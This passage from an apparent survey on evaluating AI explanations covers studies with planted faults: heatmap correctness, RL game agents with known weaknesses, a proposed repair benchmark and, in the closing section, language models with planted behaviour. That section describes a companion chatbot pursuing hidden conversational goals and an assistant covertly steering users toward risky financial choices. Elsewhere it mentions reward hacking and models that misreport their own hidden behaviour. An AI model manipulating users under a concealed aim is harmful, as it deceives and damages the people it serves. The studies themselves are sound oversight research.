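A supplied explanation might correct people's mistakes about a system or add new ones. To find out which, the experimenter keeps the system the same for everyone and changes only the explanation. With the faulty parcel sorter, which sends large parcels and red ones to lane A, every participant could watch the same parcels being sorted and then predict the lanes for the same new parcels. Only the explanatory note beside each parcel would differ between groups.

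A correct note can easily differ from a wrong one in ways the experimenter didn't intend, such as being longer or mentioning more features. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* criticises earlier studies for comparing explanation tools whose heatmaps differed in complexity and appearance as well as correctness, since any of these differences could have affected the participants.

### Which groups to compare

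Suppose a small red parcel has gone to lane A, and one group sees the correct note, "Lane A because the parcel is red". The table shows what the experimenter can learn by comparing this group with three others.

| Comparison group | Note beside the parcel | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | Whether the correct note helps at all |
| Uninformative explanation | "Lane A because the sorter's rules chose it" | Whether the content of the note matters, or only having something to read |
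| Wrong explanation | "Lane A because the parcel has no star" | How much correctness matters |

Testing whether correct notes help requires a group without notes, as well as a group with wrong ones. Suppose people with correct notes predict 80% of parcels correctly and people with wrong notes predict 60%. Either the correct notes helped or the wrong ones did harm. If the group without notes scored 60%, the correct notes helped, and if it scored 80%, the wrong ones did harm.

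In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared informative explanations with uninformative ones and with none. Their 189 participants learned to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. An online calculator supplied the right answers. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each one. For a person who should wait until 70, the informative explanation was that people with long lives gain from higher monthly payments. The uninformative one was only that claiming at 70 would bring the most money in the long run.

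In a test without explanations, people who had practised with informative explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 2.9 years for those who had practised with none and 3.1 for those who had practised with uninformative ones. Informative explanations were clearly better than uninformative ones, but their advantage over no explanation could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). The advantage over no explanation was statistically significant when the researchers compared bonus payments, which fell with each year of error and reached zero at four years.

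The group with informative explanations had also made the smallest errors during practice. Its members may have learned quickly from the first few explanations, or they may have been slightly better from the start. A short test before practice would have distinguished between these possibilities.

Uninformative explanations are hard to write because they should look like real ones. Some of those in the pension study were longer than their informative counterparts, which could have used up more of the limited practice time. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, instead reused real explanations from other cases. Their judges were language models, so the results may not apply to people, but experimenters could use the same method with human participants. However, a swapped explanation may be wrong rather than just uninformative. For example, "Lane B because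 the parcel is small and blue" would mislead anyone reading it beside a large red parcel.

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations helped people notice a planted fault. Several AI systems answered questions about pictures, but sometimes received a greyscale copy of a picture that participants saw in colour. Of the 160 participants, half saw only the answers and half also saw the systems' own explanations. After each answer, participants rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5.

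The explanations led people to rate the systems' abilities more highly, including the ability to recognise colours, which the researchers had removed. For the greyscale pictures, all of which the systems had got wrong, the average rating for recognising colours was about 1.7 without explanations and 2.2 with them. Ratings for recognising shapes and materials also rose. The explanations often mentioned colours that a system could guess from the question or the scene, such as green trees.

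Each participant saw a mixture of systems with and without the fault, so nobody could learn one system's weakness from repeated cases. No group received uninformative explanations, so the higher ratings might have come from the mention of colours or just from seeing a fluent sentence after each answer.

### Moving a heatmap off target

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* varied the correctness of explanations by degrees. The researchers showed 200 people a series of lines that a simulated AI sorted into class A or class B. Each line was a random walk of 200 points, in which every point was a small random step up or down from the last. The researchers then added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that was 30 points wide. The random steps produced bumps of similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to pick out.

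A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that determined the class, but people still had to discover that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. For three of the four groups, the researchers moved the highlighting sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part. At 70%, it covered about 21 of the 30 important points and nine points beside them. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

Participants predicted the class of each of 20 lines, with feedback after each prediction, and then did the same for 20 more lines without feedback. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used. The table shows their accuracy on the last 20 lines, where guessing would give 50%.

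| Overlap with the right part | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

### Testing for a drop and for a negligible drop

Accuracy fell at each step, but some of the differences could be due to chance. A test that fails to detect a drop does not show that there was none, because the study may have been too small. The researchers therefore ran two tests on each pair of groups. One looked for any drop, and the other for evidence that a drop was smaller than ten percentage points, which is two extra errors in 20 predictions:

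t₀ = d / SE

t₁ = (d + 0.10) / SE

Here d is the accuracy of the group with the less correct heatmaps minus the other group's accuracy. SE is the standard error of d, which measures how much d would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study. A t₀ below about −1.66 counts as evidence of a drop, and a t₁ above about 1.66 counts as evidence that any drop is smaller than ten points.

Between the 100% and 85% groups, d was −0.066 and SE was about 0.042, so t₀ was about −1.6 and t₁ about 0.8. Neither reached its threshold, so this comparison was inconclusive. In the table, a negative drop means a gain.

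| Groups compared | Drop in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Evidence of a drop? | Evidence that it is under 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 85% | 6.6 points | −1.7 to 14.8 | No | No |
| 100% and 70% | 14.6 points | 7.0 to 22.2 | Yes | No |
| 100% and 55% | 16.5 points | 9.0 to 24.0 | Yes | No |
| 85% and 70% | 8.1 points | 1.9 to 14.2 | Yes | No |
| 70% and 55% | 1.9 points | −3.2 to 7.0 | No | Yes |

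The result for 100% and 85% was inconclusive largely because scores in those groups varied more than the researchers had planned for. With the planned standard deviation of 17.3 points, t₀ would have been about −1.9 and the same drop would have counted as real. With the variation they found, they would have needed about 125 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size.

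The researchers suggest that there may be a threshold between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. But the 70% group scored only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further, and a steady decline that stopped at the level of guessing would look much the same.

### Predicting without naming the rule

The 69% average combines two different groups. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the lines correctly, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time. Many of the others scored close to 50%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

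Only 12 of the 23 accurate predictors named the rule. Nine described something else, such as the line's overall trend, and two gave no pattern. There are several possible reasons:

- **They could not put the rule into words.** The lines were abstract and unfamiliar, so someone might recognise the right shape without knowing how to describe it. This could also explain some of the wrong answers, if people felt they had to write something.
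- **They had learned a different rule that usually worked.** For example, someone might have judged whether the highlighted part looked high or low without thinking of it as a peak or a valley.
- **The markers misjudged their answers.** Two markers agreed on 86.5% of all the answers before discussing the rest (kappa 0.745). Mistakes in marking could explain a few of the 11 cases, but probably not most of them.

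The experiment cannot separate the first two reasons. Adding lines that have a highlighted peak but fall overall would help separate them for people who said the AI uses the trend.

Knowing the rule did not guarantee accurate predictions either. Of the 17 people in the 85% group who named it, nine scored below 80%. The highlighting may have drawn their attention to part of the wrong bump. Some people may also have had trouble with the heatmap itself, since six of those with fully correct heatmaps described only the highlighting, not the shape of the line.

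The study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether any of the heatmaps helped. The 70% heatmaps would be almost useless if people without heatmaps scored 50%, and harmful if those people scored 60% by looking for the most prominent bump. A group whose heatmaps highlighted a random part of the line would also have been useful for measuring the effect of highlighting that carried no information.

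The simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. With a planted fault, an explanation can be correct about the AI but wrong about the task. For example, "Lane A because the parcel is red" correctly explains what the faulty sorter did, but a participant might take it as a reason why lane A was the right choice. The researchers propose varying the correctness of the AI and of its explanations separately.

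### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can be true and still leave out most of the rule. For example, "Red parcels go to lane A" is true of the faulty sorter but leaves out the large parcels. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, use "soundness" for how truthful each part of an explanation is, and "completeness" for how much of the system it covers.

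They tested both with a music recommender they had built. It found 15 listeners with tastes similar to the participant's and chose artists based on what those listeners played. Then 100 decision trees predicted which of those artists' songs the participant would like, from features such as tempo and loudness. Because the researchers knew this process, they could check whether what people said about it was correct.

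The 17 participants each heard up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. The most sound explanations showed some of the actual decision trees. Less sound ones showed a single simpler tree instead, and the least sound showed a tree that used only one feature. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many similar listeners the explanations listed and whether they included other information, such as a flow chart of the whole process.

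| Soundness | Completeness | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and mostly high trust in the explanations |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly low scores |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores, and high perceived effort |
| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people, so this is still a hypothesis to test. The sounder explanations were also more complicated, since they showed several trees with many features. People who struggled with them may have been struggling with the complexity, so their difficulty doesn't show that soundness is unimportant.

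This result differs from the heatmap experiment, where less correct explanations clearly reduced accuracy. The reason may be that the simplified trees still pointed to a feature that helped predict the recommendations, while the misplaced heatmaps pointed partly to random noise. An explanation that simplifies the truth may do less harm than one that directs people to the wrong place.

Every participant had a sheet listing everything the recommender used, but each of them at some point assumed that it also used something it had no access to, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One woman had read the sheet several times before she asked whether the recommender took account of the lyrics. She read it again and decided that it probably did not.

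### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people faithful explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of disease. Each participant saw four kinds:

- **Feature importance** was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each factor overall.
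- **A decision surface** showed how the prediction for one person would change with two factors, while the others stayed the same.
- **A counterfactual** gave a small change that would have turned a high-risk prediction into a low-risk one.
- **Model architecture** was the model itself, shown as a decision tree or as an equation with its coefficients.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of the statements could be checked against the explanation. For example, a decision surface for glucose and body mass index does not show whether these are the two most influential factors, because it leaves out the effects of the other five.

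| Explanation | Correct when the explanation gave the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures are back-calculated from the published regression. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance with three of the four explanations. People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the feature importance or the model architecture were also more confident than those who realised they could not draw one.

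The evidence is mixed for Xuan and colleagues' claim that the explanations people found easiest to understand were also the most misleading. Counterfactuals were the hardest to understand and led to the fewest unsupported conclusions. But although people understood feature importance much better than model architecture, the difference between the two on the unanswerable statements could be due to chance.

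Part of the problem may have been the question format. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for half of the eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average. They may have assumed that a test question must have a definite answer. People might also choose "cannot infer" because they are confused, which would raise the score of a confusing explanation. An experimenter could check for this by reporting how often people chose "cannot infer" for statements they could have judged.

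### Satisfaction and measured understanding

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing what they learned from it. In the pension study, the group given informative explanations did better on the test than the group given uninformative ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI. An equivalence test by Shymanski and colleagues gave fairly good evidence that the difference in satisfaction was less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Their earlier study with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), also found better performance with informative explanations but no significant difference in satisfaction.

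Two of the three statements about satisfaction with the AI were about whether people enjoyed using it, which they could do without learning anything. Ratings of how much the explanations helped were more closely related to performance (a correlation of −0.32 with test error). However, people gave these ratings after seeing their test results, so those who had done well may have given the explanations some of the credit.

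Participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* rated five statements about the explanations, including one that they now understood how the AI worked. Of those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed with that statement. So did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, although both groups had barely done better than guessing.

Averaged over the four groups, none of the five ratings had a correlation above 0.24 with accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in the group that saw fully correct heatmaps, but were mostly close to zero in the other groups. The researchers conclude that people's ratings reflected their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

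Luck could explain some of this pattern. If everyone in a group guessed on 20 questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The standard deviations in the 70% and 55% groups were only 13.1 and 12.5, so about three-quarters of the variance in their scores could have come from luck, and no rating could have predicted that part. Luck is a weaker explanation for the 85% group, where scores varied more but most of the correlations were still close to zero. With about 50 people in each group, all these correlations are imprecise.

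Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how people's ratings of their own understanding change when someone tests it. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something the illusion of explanatory depth. In experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices after trying to explain how the devices worked.

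Chromik and colleagues showed people a table of loan requests with an AI's prediction of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each detail, such as the borrower's education, had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The study had 107 participants online and another 40 on a video call with a researcher. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

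| When people rated their understanding | Online | With a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions alone | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After seeing the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting the AI's answers | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but on average the online group got only 2.66 of the eight predictions right and the supervised group got 2.85. Guessing would get 1.86. By the end, online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. Writing an account of the AI clearly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, where a researcher was present. That group spent longer on the writing, so they may have taken it more seriously.

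The study had no group that continued without explanations, so the initial rise from 4.33 to 4.75 may have come partly from spending more time with the predictions. The final fall may exaggerate the illusion, because six of the eight questions asked people to choose among five ranges of risk, and someone who knew roughly how the AI worked could still score low and feel discouraged. Experimenters could instead ask people before the test how many questions they expect to get right, then compare that number with their score.

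## Finding faults in trained agents

Suppose an experimenter trains a neural network to sort parcels by size but leaves its size sensor switched off. Most large parcels in the training data are red, so the network may learn to sort by colour instead. The experimenter knows why the network makes mistakes but doesn't know everything it has learned. The network therefore falls between a system with written rules and an ordinary trained model.

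Someone looking for the fault can succeed at four levels:

- **Noticing** means realising that some parcels go to the wrong lane.
- **Locating** means working out which ones, such as large blue parcels.
- **Naming the cause** means saying that the sorter has no information about size.
- **Repairing** means making it work, for instance by switching the sensor on and retraining the network.

The experimenter can check a named cause against the change they made. To check a named location, they first have to run the trained sorter to see which parcels it gets wrong.

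### Frogger players with known weaknesses

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train three agents to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road, then jumps across a river on logs. They tuned one agent to play well and gave each of the other two a weakness. They ran each agent for 2,000 games, with three lives per game, to see how these changes affected its play.

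| Agent | What the researchers changed | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Nothing | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | It detected cars from two to three times as far away | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | It lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, instead of 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

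The high-vision agent was so cautious about distant cars that it usually ran out of time. The fear-water agent never jumped into the river, and most of its deaths happened when a car hit it near the grass strip on the riverbank. The penalty only partly explains this weakness, because the researchers also lowered the agent's initial estimates of how rewarding each action would be, which made it explore less.

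The study analysed answers from 77 people. Each saw six of 11 kinds of video summary, with clips of the three agents side by side. The researchers called the agents "players" and wanted participants to think the players were human. Participants said whether each player needed help and in which of four regions it needed more practice, but not what was wrong with it, so the study measured only whether they could notice and locate faults.

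The researchers compared where each agent had died with participants' answers about practice. In the table, 0 means the two patterns matched and 1 means they were as different as possible.

| What the video summary showed | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's best moments | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Its worst moments | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
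| One clip of each type | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| One continuous sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

A mixture of common and rare situations worked well for two of the agents, but no summary worked for the fear-water agent. This was partly because the marking used deaths to measure where an agent needed practice. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so it was counted as needing no practice there. But Sequeira and Gervasio say that its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs, so a participant who gave that answer would have moved the score further from the value treated as correct. The measure also left out lives lost to the time limit, which made up 70% of the high-vision agent's losses.

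### An agent that could not see its own ship

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested whether people could also name a fault's cause. They trained one agent to play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens from behind barriers. They trained a second agent with the ship hidden from its view.

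The experimenters had first tried hiding other parts of the screen. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, which made the fault too obvious. One that could not see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent had learned their positions during training. Changing a trained agent's inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a visible fault, and the experimenter has to check for one.

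Sixty people watched a video of each agent, then said which one had a malfunction and which of four objects it could not see. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Each explanation showed a moment from the game beside a changed version in which the agent would have acted differently, with the changes highlighted. For half the participants, a neural network generated the changed image. The other half saw the most similar real moment the researchers could find in a large set of recorded play.

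| Explanations | When people answered | Chose the faulty agent | Chose the normal agent | Could not tell | Also named the ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Before | 17 of 30 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated images | After | 27 of 30 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Real images | Before | 19 of 30 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Real images | After | 14 of 30 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

With generated images, the share of people who identified the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% also named the ship. Practice cannot explain this, because the group with real images had the same practice and did not get better at identifying the agent. The real images often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and some showed the ship in a new place, whereas the faulty agent's ship never moved in the generated images.

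The fall from 63% to 47% in the other group could be due to chance. The number of people who wrongly chose the normal agent stayed at nine, so the real images seem to have made people less sure rather than more likely to blame the wrong agent.

Someone guessing at random would choose both the right agent and the right object 12.5% of the time. If all 60 participants had guessed at first, about seven or eight would have been right, but none were. They probably assumed that an agent playing well must be able to see its own ship. The 60% is more impressive because the explanations had to correct that assumption. But participants only had to pick the cause from a list of four, and fewer might have identified it without the list.

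### Finding what triggers a fault

Participants in both of these experiments saw clips or images that someone else had selected. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) describes a tool that lets people search recordings of an agent for the situations they want to see. The agent drives a car on a simulated motorway. Users use menus to choose a starting situation, a final situation and a condition in between. The menus allow 30,000 different queries, according to a fuller account (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025, *ASQ-IT*).

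The tool turns each query into a logical formula about time. Suppose a user wants clips that start with the agent in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4, with the agent staying behind a car throughout. The formula is

lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next moment", and U means "until". The program searches the recordings for stretches that satisfy the formula and displays up to four at a time.

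To make a faulty driver, the researchers combined two trained agents. The first drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in lane 2 below another car on the screen, and then the second took over. In one version the second agent preferred the top lane, and in another it tried to hit other cars. The researchers knew the exact trigger, although both agents had learned to drive by themselves.

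Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI tried to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched videos chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects important moments. The first task used the driver that switched to preferring the top lane. Participants chose its trigger from four options and described how its behaviour changed. All eight ASQ-IT users chose the right trigger. In the second task, the researchers told participants that the car was trying to collide with others and showed them two examples. Participants guessed the trigger, then used their tool to test the guess.

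Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their guess, and four of the six improved their score. Only one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users changed hers, and her score fell. The paper also reports that three of the five gave up the correct trigger for a broader one, which is hard to reconcile with only one changing her guess. With so few people, the study is more useful for showing how they searched. ASQ-IT users could ask for the situation they suspected and see whether the car misbehaved, while HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for that situation to come up, like participants who can only watch the parcel sorter.

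### Reviewing decisions one at a time

After-Action Review for AI gives people a routine for assessing an agent. It is based on a debriefing method that the US Army developed for reviewing human decisions. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what should have happened, and the assessor says what happened, why, and what they learned. The assessor then draws general lessons from all the decisions.

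*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the routine with 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. The participants watched an agent play a battle game based on StarCraft 2. A diagram showed some of the moves the agent had considered and what it predicted would follow from each. Thirty-three participants followed the routine, answering questions about each problem and labelling it. The other 32 saw the same diagram and reported problems in any order.

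The researchers had selected ten faults in the agent's predictions. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would recover, which the rules of the game do not allow. The researchers could tell from the rules that these predictions were wrong, but they had not planted the causes in the agent. The faults had arisen naturally in training, and the researchers exaggerated nine of them by changing values in the diagram. Participants could earn one point for marking where a fault was and another for describing it.

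| Average per person | With the routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the available points earned) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (points earned relative to reports made) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The routine clearly helped, although people who used it also spent more time on the task. Khanna and colleagues write that it made people almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when successes are not rare. People with the routine scored about three times as many points as those without it, but still missed more than three-quarters of the points in a session that lasted about two hours.

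### Counting false alarms

A person who reports a problem everywhere will find every fault, so a study also needs to count false alarms. Khanna and colleagues did this through precision:

recall = points / (2 × 10)

precision = points / (2 × number of reports)

Suppose someone makes 13 reports, marks three of the ten faults correctly and fully describes two of them. They score 5 points, so recall is 5/20, or 25%, and precision is 5/26, or 19%. Each false alarm lowers precision by adding a report without adding points.

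People with the routine made about seven more reports than the others. Those extra reports earned about three of a possible 14 points (22%), so they were no less accurate than the rest. But precision also falls when someone reports the same fault twice or finds a real problem that is not among the ten. The researchers had told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem," so some of the apparent false alarms may have been reasonable reports.

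The other studies treated false alarms differently.

| Study | Levels measured | What happened to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Gervasio | Noticing and locating | It changed the overall pattern of answers, with no separate count |
| Olson and colleagues | Noticing, and naming the cause from a list | Choosing the normal agent counted separately from "can't tell" |
| Amitai and colleagues | Noticing (first task only), and locating the trigger | An unrelated trigger scored 0; naming the right one among several guesses scored 2 out of 3 |
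| Khanna and colleagues | Noticing, locating and describing | It lowered precision |

The Frogger measure compares regions with each other, so it gives the same result whether everyone says that a player needs practice in all four regions or nobody selects any.

In the Space Invaders experiment, participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty. Their answers show whether they could compare the agents, but not whether they would have suspected a fault without being told about one. Showing some participants two normal agents, with "neither" as a possible answer, would have tested this. In the first driving task, participants had to describe how the car's behaviour changed, so they knew there was a change. In the second, the researchers told them what the fault was.

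### A planned benchmark based on repair

Participants in these four experiments were not asked to repair the agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark that would test repair. A language model that writes code would receive a broken agent and an explanation method. The model could read the agent's code, run experiments, use the explanation method repeatedly and retrain the agent before submitting a repair.

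The planned faults include:

- **Clipped rewards.** An agent collects treasure on a grid, but training removes the difference in value between large and small treasures.
- **Short-sightedness.** Each step of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure is worth 10 and a small one 1, so a large one two steps further away counts as only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, and the agent prefers the small one.
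- **Sensor drift.** An agent that cools a data centre receives a temperature reading 5°C too high.
- **A change of season.** The cooling agent trains on summer weather and then has to work in winter.
- **Reward hacking.** An agent controlling traffic lights switches them back and forth, which raises the number of cars passing per second but makes the queues longer.

The score measures how much of the lost performance the repair restores:

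score = (repaired − broken) / (clean − broken)

"Clean" is the performance of an agent without the fault. If the broken agent scores 10 points in its task, the clean one 40 and the repaired one 34, the repair score is 24/30, or 0.8. The main score is limited to the range from 0 to 1, but the researchers also plan to report the score without these limits so they can see when a repair makes performance worse.

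A good coding model may repair the agent without any explanation, so the benchmark includes a baseline without an explanation method. If the model scores 0.6 on its own and 0.8 with a method, the method gets credit for the extra 0.2. In the upper control, which the researchers call a "cheat oracle", the model receives a plain description of the fault. They expect this to produce high scores but not always perfect ones, since knowing what is wrong does not guarantee a working repair. They also expect at least one method to do harm by drawing the model's attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

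The paper, from August 2026, presents a design and hypotheses but no results, and leaves the first trial to a later paper. No results appear to have come out by early December.

Letting the model use a method repeatedly may not always help. Rachum and colleagues point out that in the driving experiment, people using HIGHLIGHTS started with more correct guesses than people using ASQ-IT, who overtook them only after testing their ideas. The coding model may also use explanations differently from people. The researchers therefore suggest interviewing about 12 people with programming experience to see whether they agree with the model about which explanations help.

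### Whether a repair shows understanding

Rachum and colleagues base the benchmark on the idea that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks. Asking people to repair an agent has an advantage over marking their written explanations, because they can't repair it by repeating words from the explanation they were given. The benchmark also fits the argument in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, since ratings of understanding only record their opinions.

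But a programmer can repair an agent using general knowledge alone. A programmer who sees 0.3 where most agents use a value near 0.99 may change it without looking at what the agent does. Retraining the cooling agent on winter weather would probably help even if the programmer hadn't realised that the season was the problem. The baseline without explanations accounts for these shortcuts, but not for ones that the explanation itself suggests. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method could improve the score by "short-circuiting understanding rather than building it".

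A repair can also hide a fault instead of removing it. If someone retrains the cooling agent with the faulty sensor, it may learn to allow for the extra 5°C and perform as well as a clean agent. It would then go wrong if an engineer replaced the sensor. The Space Invaders agent that could not see the barriers had adapted in the same way, and its play gave no sign of the problem. Testing the repaired agent with a correct sensor would show whether the repair had removed the fault or hidden it.

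The repair score also doesn't penalise false alarms. If a model changes five settings, four of them needlessly, its score doesn't drop as long as performance recovers. A failed repair is just as ambiguous, because someone may fully understand the fault but lack the skill to fix it.

EvalXRL will not score whether the model identified the cause, because Rachum and colleagues expect such judgements to be subjective and unreliable. This seems too cautious for planted faults, since markers could compare a one-sentence diagnosis with the change the experimenter made. They could also ask for a prediction that depends on the cause. If a large and a small treasure are equally far away, a short-sighted agent should still prefer the large one, while an agent trained with clipped rewards should have no preference. Someone who fixed the agent by restoring the usual settings might not know which to expect.

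## Language models with planted behaviour

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a language model in two ways. They can write hidden instructions, usually in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the conversation and the user does not see. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour. Either way, the researchers know what they planted but not everything the model will do.

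Hidden instructions leave the rest of the model as its developer made it, so an experimenter who tells a chatbot to keep changing the subject may be unable to tell whether a surprising reply came from the instruction or from the developer's training.

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than the examples contain. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on narrow material, such as insecure code, began to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. A participant who says such a model gives dangerous medical advice may be right, even though the experimenter did not plant that behaviour.

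A model asked what it has learned may answer wrongly. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an existing tool that adds a small trained component to a model to make it describe its own hidden behaviour. Across seven planted behaviours, the tool's success ranged from almost perfect to zero. Where it failed, more than 95% of its descriptions named a wrong behaviour.

### A month with "Day"

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) used hidden instructions in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* For about a month, 22 adults chatted with "Day", a companion built from two language models. Before each session, one model read the participant's whole chat history, updated a profile of them and set goals for the conversation. The other wrote Day's messages. Participants knew that Day was an AI imitating a person, but not that it had goals.

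Day followed one of two strategies at a time. Under the "vertical" strategy, it kept asking about the same topic, and under the "horizontal" strategy, it acted bored and moved on. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants experienced both.

Each participant then had a 40-minute interview. They went through their own conversations, read excerpts from other people's, and finally saw Day's profile of them, its stored memories, its notes on how to talk to them and its goals.

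Half of the participants said that Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. Day did have an agenda. Sixteen participants had noticed Day adjusting to their feedback.

Seeing the goals changed how all 22 people viewed their conversations, but in different ways. One woman called Day the "mastermind of our conversation". Another said that it made no difference, because nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. Eleven people reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day learned to avoid deep subjects with them, but under the horizontal strategy Day avoided deep subjects with everyone.

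Sixteen people still credited Day with adapting, and they were partly right. The strategy did not depend on their reactions, but the profile and goals changed after every session. Someone who concluded from the reveal that Day had never adapted would still have been wrong.

Day also refused some requests, such as one for detailed role-play, and participants generally took this as Day setting its own limits. Yun and colleagues had written Day's prompts, but they could not tell whether the refusals came from the model developer's training or from its default instructions, so they had no ground truth for this part of Day's behaviour.

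The study was about who seemed to control the conversation, so the researchers did not mark people's accounts as right or wrong. They could have marked accounts of the strategies, for example by asking the 18 people who had experienced both strategies to find where in their transcripts Day changed strategy. They would have needed to ask before showing participants excerpts from other people's chats, which often led them to suspect a programmed pattern.

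### An assistant with a hidden incentive

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave an assistant a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. In early interviews, the assistant pursued this aim so openly that people often recognised it without help, so the researchers made its behaviour subtler.

In the main experiment, 488 people each sent the assistant between seven and ten messages. After the third reply, 238 of them began to see warnings that labelled manipulative passages, named the tactic and described its possible aim. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat window. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the assistant was promoting, and people with warnings moved 3.3.

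Before revealing the assistant's aim, Smith and colleagues asked everyone what they thought it was. They collected these answers for exploratory purposes and do not report them, so the paper does not show how many people had worked out the aim. They do report how people rated the advice before and after learning the aim.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | No warnings: before | No warnings: after | Warnings: before | Warnings: after |
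|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| It was well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| It was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| It was helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
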